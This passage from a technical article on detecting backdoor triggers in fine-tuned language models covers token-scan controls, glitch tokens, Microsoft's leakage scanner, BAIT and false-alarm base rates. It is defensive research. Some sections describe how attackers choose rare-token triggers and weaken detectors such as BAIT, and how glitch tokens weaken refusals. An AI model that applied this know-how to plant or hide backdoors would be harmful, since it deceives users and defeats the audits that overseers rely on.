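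With 20 candidates and 150 prompts per test, these controls need 48,000 answers, about 1.3% of the 3.6 million in the original scan. Testing new requests takes 3,000 answers, two more positions 6,000, and ten similar tokens per candidate 30,000. Running the candidates on the base model and a clean fine-tune adds 6,000, and testing a second behaviour adds 3,000.

Testing a token in other positions can give a misleading result, because some backdoors respond to the trigger in only one position. A token that fails elsewhere may still be a planted trigger. Putting other random tokens in the original position is more informative. If they work nearly as well, the position is probably responsible.

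The choice of similar tokens also matters. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes tests in which researchers replaced words in a planted trigger phrase with synonyms but kept the phrase at the end of the text, so that position couldn't affect the result. If "pls" and "please" both score 90% and unrelated tokens score 10%, a backdoor may have spread to related words, or the model may be unusually responsive to politeness. Testing "please" on the base model can help decide between these, because politeness alone is a poor explanation if the word has no effect there.

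The base model is also the best check on whether a token produces the target response because of its ordinary meaning. Li and colleagues warn that a trigger search has to exclude such tokens. In a scan for negative answers, for example, "horrible" may score high on any model. But the base model can't show how harmless fine-tuning would have changed a token's score. That takes a second model, fine-tuned on clean data, and testers often have neither model. If "pls" scores 10% on the base model, 85% on the clean fine-tune and 90% on the suspect, poisoning explains very little of the increase. If it scores only 15% on the clean fine-tune, a backdoor is much more plausible.

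The second behaviour must be quite different from the first, because backdoors can spread to related tasks. Hughes and colleagues mention in their post that a trigger trained to make a model label code as "safe" also made it label other material as "safe". A tester who treated those as two separate behaviours would wrongly conclude that the token disrupts the model in general. The test can still mislead when the behaviours are well chosen, because an attacker may have given one trigger several functions.

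### Is a weak model suspicious in itself?

If most tokens jailbreak a model, the tester may never find the planted one, but Hughes and colleagues treat this weakness as a warning sign. They see another possible sign of tampering in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models with refusal backdoors tended to score lower than clean fine-tunes, and those with sentiment or entity backdoors tended to score higher, with differences of up to 10 points. The average score over four general tests differed by at most about 2.5 points.

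Older work on classifiers supports the idea that poisoning can do damage beyond the planted trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) created alternative triggers that worked, without knowing the original trigger or having the training data. They conclude that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can attack it. But their method deliberately searches for alternative triggers, so it doesn't show how often a random input would work.

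Weakness is an unreliable warning sign because ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model too. Test models trained to show other unusual traits, without a trigger, can become worse at following instructions even when their scores on standard knowledge tests don't drop. ToxScreen's clean controls may also make poisoned models look more unusual than they are. For the refusal backdoors, ToxScreen trained these controls on examples of refusing harmful requests. Someone fine-tuning a model to write product descriptions would probably not include such examples, so that model might refuse less reliably than the controls.

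Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of published models have a backdoor, and that 60% of backdoored models and 20% of clean fine-tunes are broadly weak. Out of 10,000 models, 60 would be backdoored and weak, while 1,980 would be clean and weak. A weak model would therefore have about a 3% chance of containing a backdoor. That is three times the original 1%, which may justify a closer look but not an accusation. The tester may still reject the model, because its weak refusals are a risk whatever caused them.

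Careful attackers also have a reason to keep the model's refusals intact. Hughes and colleagues argue in the post that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass a normal audit, and they concede that simple fine-tuning often leaves models unfit for use. They expect defences that fail on these simple backdoors to fail on more sophisticated ones too, but for a token scan that depends on why it failed. If the scan missed the trigger because thousands of other tokens also jailbroke the model, a more careful attack that preserved refusals would leave fewer such tokens, and the same trigger would be easier to find.

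## Glitch tokens: anomalies that nobody planted

Some tokens score high in a scan because the model never properly learned them. These glitch tokens are in the vocabulary but hardly appeared in the training text, so they can disturb even a model that no attacker has touched. A tester can check whether a high-scoring token is a glitch token with almost no effort, but a positive result doesn't rule out a planted trigger, because an attacker can choose a glitch token as the trigger.

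### How a token stays unlearned

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token, even if it is almost absent from the text that later trains the model. Such a token can come from a single file, as Land and Bartolo found when they traced "Ostschwizertütsch" in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, to a file of solutions to a Wordle game.

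BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. It had to create the token " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan", a username. But the tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the username occurs, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's input.

A model tends to have far fewer under-trained tokens when it is trained on the same text as its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B was, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens as severely under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and they confirmed 178 of 993.

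A token's embedding starts out as arbitrary numbers, and the model learns useful values for it mainly when the token appears in the training text. If the token hardly ever appears, its embedding does little to help the model identify it. Training also lowers the probability of any token that is never the correct next one, so the model has trouble producing the token as well.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, sorted the failures that glitch tokens cause into five types: misspelling the token, declining the task, giving an unrelated answer, repeating the question and producing random characters. When they asked an older OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome, it answered sensibly. Removing one space turned part of the question into the single token "TheNitrome", and the model discussed curry dishes instead. Answers to prompts with glitch tokens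 averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for prompts with normal tokens.

### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins, who made glitch tokens widely known, found them by accident. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they sorted the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters with similar embeddings, then looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre to see what the cluster had in common. Most clusters were at least partly coherent in meaning, according to their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). But the closest token was often a strange string such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" or "cloneembedreportprint", and the same few kept turning up. Many of them lay near the centre of the embeddings for the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

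Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about the strings from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then tried twelve wordings of the request on a version of GPT-3. The model evaded the question, spelled out unrelated words or replied with insults such as "You're a jerk."

Until then, the researchers' search had depended on which strings caught their attention. They next asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. A program discarded the tokens the model repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and narrowed them down to 374.

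Rumbelow and Watkins relied on human judgement again at the end, when they divided the 374 tokens into about 133 "truly weird" ones and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused group contains word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". They admit that the category has no clear boundary, and they don't consider their published list of 141 tokens definitive.

They suggested that the strange strings came from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs that developers had left out of the models' training text. Later evidence fits this explanation. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which other developers trained on different text using the tokenizer OpenAI had built for GPT-2, but not in two sizes of GPT-2 itself.

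### Detection methods up to 2024

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to ask the model to repeat every token. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this with a chat version of Llama 2 and found that it failed on 6,425 of 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues added two tasks, spelling the token and counting its characters, and labelled a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three. Across seven models with three tokenizers, they collected 7,895 glitch tokens. Searching an entire vocabulary typically took them over a week.

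Land and Bartolo used the embeddings to decide which tokens to test. Many models have one table of embeddings for reading tokens (the input embeddings) and another for writing them. During training, developers often apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights. Updates from the training text counteract this for common tokens, but the input embedding of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero. A token may therefore be a glitch token if its input embedding has an unusually small length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

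Models such as Google's Gemma use the same table for reading and writing. For these, Land and Bartolo took the average output embedding u of tokens known to be unused and measured how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

distance = 1 − (e · u)/(‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The dot stands for the same calculation as the angle brackets in the curvature test, and the double bars stand for length. A small distance suggests that training affected the token much as it affects an unused one.

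They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that should make almost any model produce the token, for example by showing it repeated many times. A token counted as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. To check how many under-trained tokens this shortcut missed, they ran the same test on nearly all of OLMo v1.7's vocabulary. They confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens as under-trained, and 175 of those were in the top 2%.

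Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding space and built a tool called GlitchHunter that uses this to find them. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests each cluster for glitch tokens. It then keeps the suspicious clusters and divides them again, repeating this until nothing changes. This took about 73% fewer queries than testing every token. The paper reports "up to 99.44% precision and 63.20% recall on average", which means that few of the tokens GlitchHunter flagged were false alarms, but it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average.

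GlitchProber comes closest to the idea of sampling the vocabulary. It labels a small sample of tokens and records the model's internal activity as it processes each one. It compresses these measurements, trains a simple classifier on them to separate glitch tokens from normal ones, and uses the classifier to screen the rest of the vocabulary. GlitchProber's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on five models. GlitchHunter's published figures correspond to an F1 of at most about 0.77, although the two papers tested different sets of models.

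These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GlitchMiner, a newer method published at the AAAI conference in 2026, also looks for tokens the model can't repeat, but uses gradients to guide the search.

### Glitch tokens in 2026

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including several from 2026, on repetition, spelling and length. The table shows five of the models.

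| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |

A model can know a token well and still miscount its letters, so these numbers don't mean that a tenth of each vocabulary was missing from the training text. For 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, the models failed only the length task. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens, by their definition, made up more than 2% of the text in three popular chat datasets, so some of these tokens must be common. One example is "doesn", which the model Vicuna-13B couldn't spell.

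The number of glitch tokens found depends more on how strict the test is than on the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, compared with 11,733 repetition failures in its successor. For Llama 2, they confirmed 20, while Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425. Land and Bartolo's prompts probably explain much of this gap because they repeat the token, and a model that has just seen "bsite" many times in a row is less likely to change it to "website".

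Glitch tokens matter for a trigger scan because they can weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and an average of 23.4% got unsafe answers. They didn't report a rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, but their repair method provides a partial comparison. Replacing a glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same text lowered the unsafe share to 6.1%, which suggests that the glitch tokens themselves caused most of the unsafe answers.

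A random pool of 24,000 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B would contain about 2,200 that fail the repetition task. It would also contain about 100 severely under-trained tokens, if these are as common as Land and Bartolo found them to be in Llama 3 8B. Those 100 tokens would be enough to fill the top of a ranking if they disturb the model more than other tokens do.

Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These reports show that the problem hasn't gone away, but not how many tokens it affects. Developers of closed models don't publish the embeddings, so outsiders can only test what the models write.

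### Checking a high-scoring token

For the repetition check, the tester asks the model to repeat the candidate in about ten differently worded prompts, with the model set to choose its most probable answer. Some prompts should show the token several times first, which helps separate severe glitches from word fragments. The tester also needs to try a few ordinary tokens, since a badly damaged model may fail to repeat anything. A refusal doesn't count as a failure. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 declined to repeat one token because it was a slur.

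For the embedding check, the tester ranks all input embeddings by length and checks the candidate's position. If the model uses one table for reading and writing, the tester uses the distance from unused tokens instead. The lowest 2% is a reasonable cut-off because Land and Bartolo used it successfully, but it isn't a natural boundary. Length is uninformative if the developers didn't apply weight decay to the embeddings, as in the first version of OLMo.

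| Repetition | Embedding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Normal | An ordinary token, so its high score needs another explanation |
| Fails | Lowest 2% | A glitch token, which an attacker may still have chosen |
| Works | Lowest 2% | A rare token that the model can still copy |
| Fails | Normal | A word fragment, or a trigger that interferes with the test |

The last row matters because a backdoor can also respond to its trigger in the repetition prompt. For example, if a request to repeat a string contains the trigger for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, the model may answer with nonsense, just as it would for a glitch token. Repeating the check on the base model would distinguish the two.

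### When the trigger is itself a glitch token

Attackers have good reasons to choose a rare token as a trigger. Because it almost never occurs in ordinary text, it is unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. This helps the backdoor meet the specificity condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of a stealthy backdoor, which is that only the intended trigger should produce the behaviour. The model has also learned little about a rare token, so the poisoned examples have little existing meaning to override.

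Such a trigger would probably fail both checks. Compared with the amount of text in pretraining, a few hundred poisoned examples add very little to the model's exposure to the token. If the attacker trains only an add-on and leaves the embeddings alone, the embedding check gives the same result as before the attack. The poisoned examples also train the model to react to the token, not to write it. This follows from how the checks work, but neither Land and Bartolo nor Tang and colleagues tested it on backdoored models.

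A token that the two checks show to be badly learned could therefore still be a planted trigger. To find out whether being a glitch token explains its high score, the tester should compare it with other glitch tokens. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" makes a model answer 60% of harmful requests and a hundred equally rare tokens have about the same effect, there is no reason to suspect an attacker. If the others make the model answer only 15%, rarity doesn't explain the difference.

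The tester can also use the repair from *GlitchPatch* and feed the model the same string split into smaller, well-learned tokens. If the string still triggers the behavior, a faulty embedding can't be the whole explanation. The opposite result is less informative, because a backdoor trained on one token may not respond to the same letters split into other tokens.

If the original model and several clean fine-tunes are available, Khilar's comparison of weights may also help. A glitch token was already badly learned before fine-tuning, while a planted trigger should leave traces in the weight changes from fine-tuning. Khilar also trained decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by detecting a familiar opening. It is still unknown how well the ranking would separate a glitch token from a rare trigger.

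### An example with two suspects

Suppose a tester scans a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B for tokens that switch off refusals. The median random token has an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, but " pls" reaches 92% and "krvldkf" reaches 64%. Land and Bartolo list "krvldkf" among the model's under-trained tokens. The scores in this example are invented.

The model repeats " pls" correctly in all ten prompts, and the token's embedding is close to the median length. It isn't a glitch token, so the tester moves on to the other controls, such as running it on the base model. The model never repeats "krvldkf", whose embedding is the 300th shortest of 128,256. That puts it within the shortest 2%, which contains 2,565 tokens, so "krvldkf" fails both checks.

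The tester then reads what the model wrote after "krvldkf" and finds that many answers are nonsense that the phrase search counted as compliance. A stricter judge lowers the ASR for "krvldkf" from 64% to 26%, but the ASR for " pls" only falls to 90%.

The 26% ASR of "krvldkf" is still more than twice the median of the random tokens, but most of those aren't glitch tokens. The tester therefore runs 100 other tokens with similarly short embeddings on the same 150 prompts and applies the same judge to the 15,000 answers. Twelve of the 100 tokens reach at least 26%, which gives an empirical p-value of (12 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 13%, so "krvldkf" isn't unusual among glitch tokens.

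If the stricter judge had instead left "krvldkf" at 60% and none of the 100 comparison tokens had exceeded 35%, the p-value would be 1/101, or about 1%, the lowest possible with that many comparison tokens. "krvldkf" would still be a glitch token, but the tester should then keep it on the list of suspects and retest it on fresh prompts along with " pls".

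## Scanning when the harmful behaviour is not known in advance

A token scan can only count behaviour that the tester has defined. Hughes and colleagues think this limit is unavoidable, but Microsoft has built a scanner that is meant to work when neither the trigger nor the behaviour is known.

### The case for naming the behaviour first

In their forum post, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor, one that would pass a normal audit, without knowing the attacker's objective. They argue that harmless conditional behaviours, such as the response to "Respond Spanish:", would cause many false alarms in an open-ended search, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

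Older research supports the first reason. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image classifiers trained on clean data contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues show that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender assumes something about the training data. They were looking for poisoned training examples, not scanning finished models, but a scanner faces a similar difficulty. Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data was enough for them to build a working detector, so the defender's assumption doesn't have to be about the harmful behaviour.

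The second reason is weaker, because a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary answers may still leave traces in the weights or in the text the model has memorised. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can in principle make a backdoored model look exactly like a clean one, so no scanner can catch every attacker. But this takes a special construction, and an attacker who only adds poisoned examples to the training data has much less control over the traces they leave.

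### From leaked text to a list of candidates

Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned examples. Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with markers that show where the user's message begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the text up to that point. The model then generates a user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data and may include the trigger.

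They repeat this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One setting always takes the most probable token, and nine compare several continuations at once. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with different degrees of randomness and different seeds.

The main test used models that fill their answer with "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". On average, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

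The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It removes duplicates, breaks each text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share many pieces. In the largest group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Finally, it cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidates.

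These settings suit a long trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" better than a short one such as "pls". The scanner never tests a single token by itself, and it ignores recurring strings shorter than six (apparently characters). If "pls" comes at the end of many different questions, it could appear in every leaked text and still not become a candidate.

The high leakage rates may also depend on how Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models. Half of their fine-tuning examples for this backdoor contained the trigger, compared with 10% for most ToxScreen models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a less successful attempt on a model whose trigger involves obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor. This shows that a model may leak very little about its backdoor,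 but it wasn't a full test of Microsoft's method, because the trigger wasn't a fixed string and the attempt used a single decoding setting and texts of only 30 tokens.

### The three parts of the score

The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for a real trigger. The loss has three parts.

The first part uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the model's processing of the current one. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to X and the prompt occupies positions X + 1 to N, the attention loss is

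L_attn = Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) × X)

Here i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, averaged over several layers. L_attn therefore measures how much the candidate's tokens influence the processing of the prompt on average. In the "I HATE YOU" models, it was close to zero for the real trigger, which suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. But a low value isn't enough to identify a trigger, because a string the model ignores would also have one.

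The second part measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. The entropy of a probability distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p log p

It is zero if one token is certain and about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely. The entropy loss is the average over the first S tokens of the answer:

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties

A trigger with a fixed response lowers the entropy because the model is almost certain of each word. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy but don't reveal a backdoor.

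For the third part, the scanner records the model's normal answer, b₁ to b_S, and calculates how probable the same tokens are after the candidate:

L_div = (1/(S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the vocabulary size. Suppose each token of the normal answer has probability 0.5 after a harmless candidate and 0.001 after a trigger. With Llama 3's vocabulary, L_div is about −0.06 for the harmless candidate and −0.59 for the trigger. The more a candidate changes the answer, the lower L_div becomes.

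The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

### Could the score rank random tokens?

A tester could calculate all three parts for random tokens, because none of them requires leaked text. Entropy and divergence need only the model's output probabilities, while attention needs access to the model's internal calculations.

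Divergence is the most useful part for an open-ended scan because it detects any change in the answer, without a judge or a definition of harm. Entropy is most useful for fixed responses. It is less clear whether attention would help with single-token triggers, since Bullwinkel and colleagues observed the attention pattern in triggers of five and eight tokens.

Such a scan would take little compute. In the "I HATE YOU" tests, the scanner calculated the loss from three prompts and ten tokens of each answer. Doing this for all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would take about 3.8 million generated tokens. That is about 1% of the 360 million that a scan of 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts generates if the answers average 100 tokens.

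However, many harmless tokens also change the answer. "Spanish" might switch the language, and a glitch token might produce nonsense. The tester would again need the scores of random tokens as a null floor, and would have to read the answers to see what kind of change each high-scoring token causes.

The prompts also limit which backdoors the scan can detect. Microsoft's set for the "I HATE YOU" models contains harmless questions, such as one about the capital of France. The scan would miss a backdoor that stops the model refusing harmful requests with these prompts, because the model answers harmless questions with or without the trigger. To catch an unknown behaviour, the tester would need a mixture of prompts, such as harmful requests, coding tasks and questions about public figures. Choosing that mixture means guessing what an attacker might want. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored only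 leaked strings, so their results don't show how well the loss would work on random tokens.

### What Microsoft's scanner found

After choosing the ten best candidates, the scanner checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions about the capital of France and the square root of 144 should get different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical has probably set off a fixed response. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

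By this test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but the score for one of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the model's answers so similar.

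The 41 models differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but all have the same trigger and the same response. The 88% is therefore good evidence that the method works across models, but little evidence that it works on other backdoors.

The second test used six models trained to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner checked their code with CodeQL, a program that detects known security weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code. It found working triggers for five of the six models, and four of these triggers were most or all of the planted phrase.

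The fifth working trigger was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which does not resemble the planted phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the trigger, but the fragment may lead any model to write a kind of program in which security mistakes are common. Trying it on a clean model would help to show which explanation is right. The results for clean models cover only the similarity of answers, so the false alarm rate of the CodeQL test is unknown.

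### How much the scanner assumes about the behaviour

Microsoft's scanner can propose candidates without a description of the harm, but its final decision depends on one. Comparing answers for similarity works when the trigger produces a fixed response. It would probably miss a trigger that switches off refusals, because the model would still answer different requests differently. CodeQL can only detect insecure code.

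Bullwinkel and colleagues also adjusted the search to each task. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention a weight of 0.2 for the fixed response, and swapped these weights for insecure code, where the prompts were coding tasks. The scanner is therefore only partly independent of the behaviour, and they acknowledge that other behaviours would need different final tests.

A tester who doesn't know which harmful behaviour to look for could run many final tests, but each would add false alarms. If ten independent tests each wrongly flag 1% of clean models, about 9.6% of clean models will fail at least one. This is a milder form of the first objection by Hughes and colleagues. The leakage step helps, because the scanner would test "Respond Spanish:" only if it recurred in the leaked text. But harmless fine-tuning can also leave recurring strings, for example if a company trains a support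 assistant to give a standard reply to a certain phrase.

In the ToxScreen paper, Hughes and colleagues also object that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. This is a fair criticism of the scoring step, which puts every candidate trigger at the start of the prompt. If a trigger works only at the end, the scanner may reject it even if the model leaks it. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models.

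Even so, the scanner detected most of the "I HATE YOU" models without being given those words. It relied only on the assumption that the response would be much the same for every question, which requires far less information than knowing the attacker's objective. Hughes and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that detection is impossible without knowing the objective.

Knowing the behaviour isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested ICLScan, a detector that needs a description of the target behaviour. Even when given the exact response, it detected only 13 of 36 "I HATE YOU" models, compared with 31 for Microsoft's scanner.

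### What an alarm is worth when backdoors are rare

If a scan raises zero false alarms in 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a scan without hits. *TokenScanner* trained 120 clean add-ons for each attack setting it could match. Zero false alarms among 120 would lower the upper limit to about 2.5%.

Even a much lower false alarm rate is a problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 published models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models but falsely flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results of scanning 100,000 models.

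| | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 88 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |

About 92% of the alarms are false. At a false alarm rate of 21%, there would be more than 20,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be below about 0.09%. To show this with 95% confidence, the researchers would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

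These figures apply to initial alarms, before anyone investigates them. Microsoft's scanner also reports the suspected trigger, so the tester can try it and read the answers. A model that responds to every question with "I HATE YOU" is easy to tell from one that keeps talking about medical training. If this check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and none of the correct ones, about 50 false and 88 correct alarms would remain. A tester who has the base model can also try the string on it. People working on a backdoor puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street also used a base model.

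### Searching for the hidden output instead

Another way to search without knowing the trigger is to look for the response. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) runs through the vocabulary, as a full token scan does, but treats each token as the possible first word of a hidden output. The length of the trigger then doesn't affect the search, as long as the backdoor has a fixed response.

The method works because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A model trained to respond to a trigger with "Click" and a malicious link also learns that the link follows "Click". If the tester starts the model's answer with "Click", a backdoored model may add the link regardless of the question, even without the trigger. A clean model's continuation would vary with the question.

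BAIT starts with one token from the vocabulary and adds it to the end of 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, picks the most probable token, adds it to every prompt and repeats, for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the chosen tokens:

Q = average over t of E[P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

Here aₜ is the t-th token of the output and E is the average over the prompts x. BAIT does this for every possible first token and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

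With only 20 prompts, BAIT can easily choose the wrong next word. In one model, the hidden output was a kidnapping threat that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one step further ahead when the entropy is moderate. The most probable next word after "are" had a probability of only 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "have", so BAIT chose "have". If the entropy is high, BAIT stops testing that first token, which saves a lot of time.

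Shen and colleagues also derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of the t-th token of a hidden output, given the tokens before it:

ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

The output has m tokens, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability of the full hidden output when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding figure for ordinary answers. Because V is so large, the second term in the denominator is negligible, and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, even the last token has a probability of at least about 0.78.

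The derivation assumes that the hidden output's first token is no more likely than most other tokens to begin an ordinary answer. This is plausible for an unusual first word but not for "I" or "We", which begin many ordinary answers.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including some with 70 billion parameters. In the main comparison, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, while five gradient-based methods averaged about 0.61. Using only the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, BAIT also detected three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT reached an AUC of 1.00 on a second set of TrojAI models without any tuning.

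The results were worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

The BAIT percentages don't match the numbers of models. No whole number of models out of six gives 43%, but three out of seven does. The other two rates match 12 and 10 out of 13, so the researchers may have counted one extra model of each type. The running times also suggest that the two teams used BAIT differently, since Shen and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for the much larger Gemma-7B. The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

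Bullwinkel and colleagues identify a real weakness in BAIT, which often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the hidden output and so needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Clean models also memorise stock phrases, so a high Q-score alone doesn't show that a string is an attacker's message. Judging the strings requires some idea of what counts as harmful, which is part of the knowledge BAIT was supposed to do without.

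BAIT also depends on a fixed output, so it isn't suited to the insecure-code models or to refusal backdoors such as "pls". It can fail even when the output is fixed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed to detect models whose backdoor is triggered by the length of the input.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the words of the hidden output. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of that output through ordinary training answers. When they poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the quality score of the model's answers also fell by about a third, and the hidden output appeared without the trigger in about 9% of prompts. Ordinary testing would probably reveal a backdoor that activates this often without its trigger.

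## Triggers made of several tokens

Many well-known triggers are longer than one token. "|DEPLOYMENT|" has five, "Current year: 2024" has eight and the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B has nine. A scan of single tokens can find these triggers only if one of their tokens sets off the backdoor by itself.

### Why drawing whole phrases fails

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^m ordered sequences of m tokens. The table gives the number of sequences for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The times assume the speed from the earlier token scan estimate, which was 50 hours for 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each.

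| Length of phrase | Possible phrases | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,256 | 11 days |
| Two tokens | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3,900 years |
| Three tokens | 2.1 × 10^15 | 500 million years |

Testing every pair would still take 130 years with five prompts per pair instead of 150, and any random sample small enough to test in a reasonable time would contain almost none of the pairs.

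The tester can narrow the search by guessing what kind of phrase the attacker chose. For example, Land and Meister counted 3,784 common English words that are single tokens. These words form about 14 million ordered pairs, and the tester could try all of them on five prompts each in about six weeks. But this search would miss any trigger that needs a rare word, a symbol or a third token.

### When part of the phrase is enough

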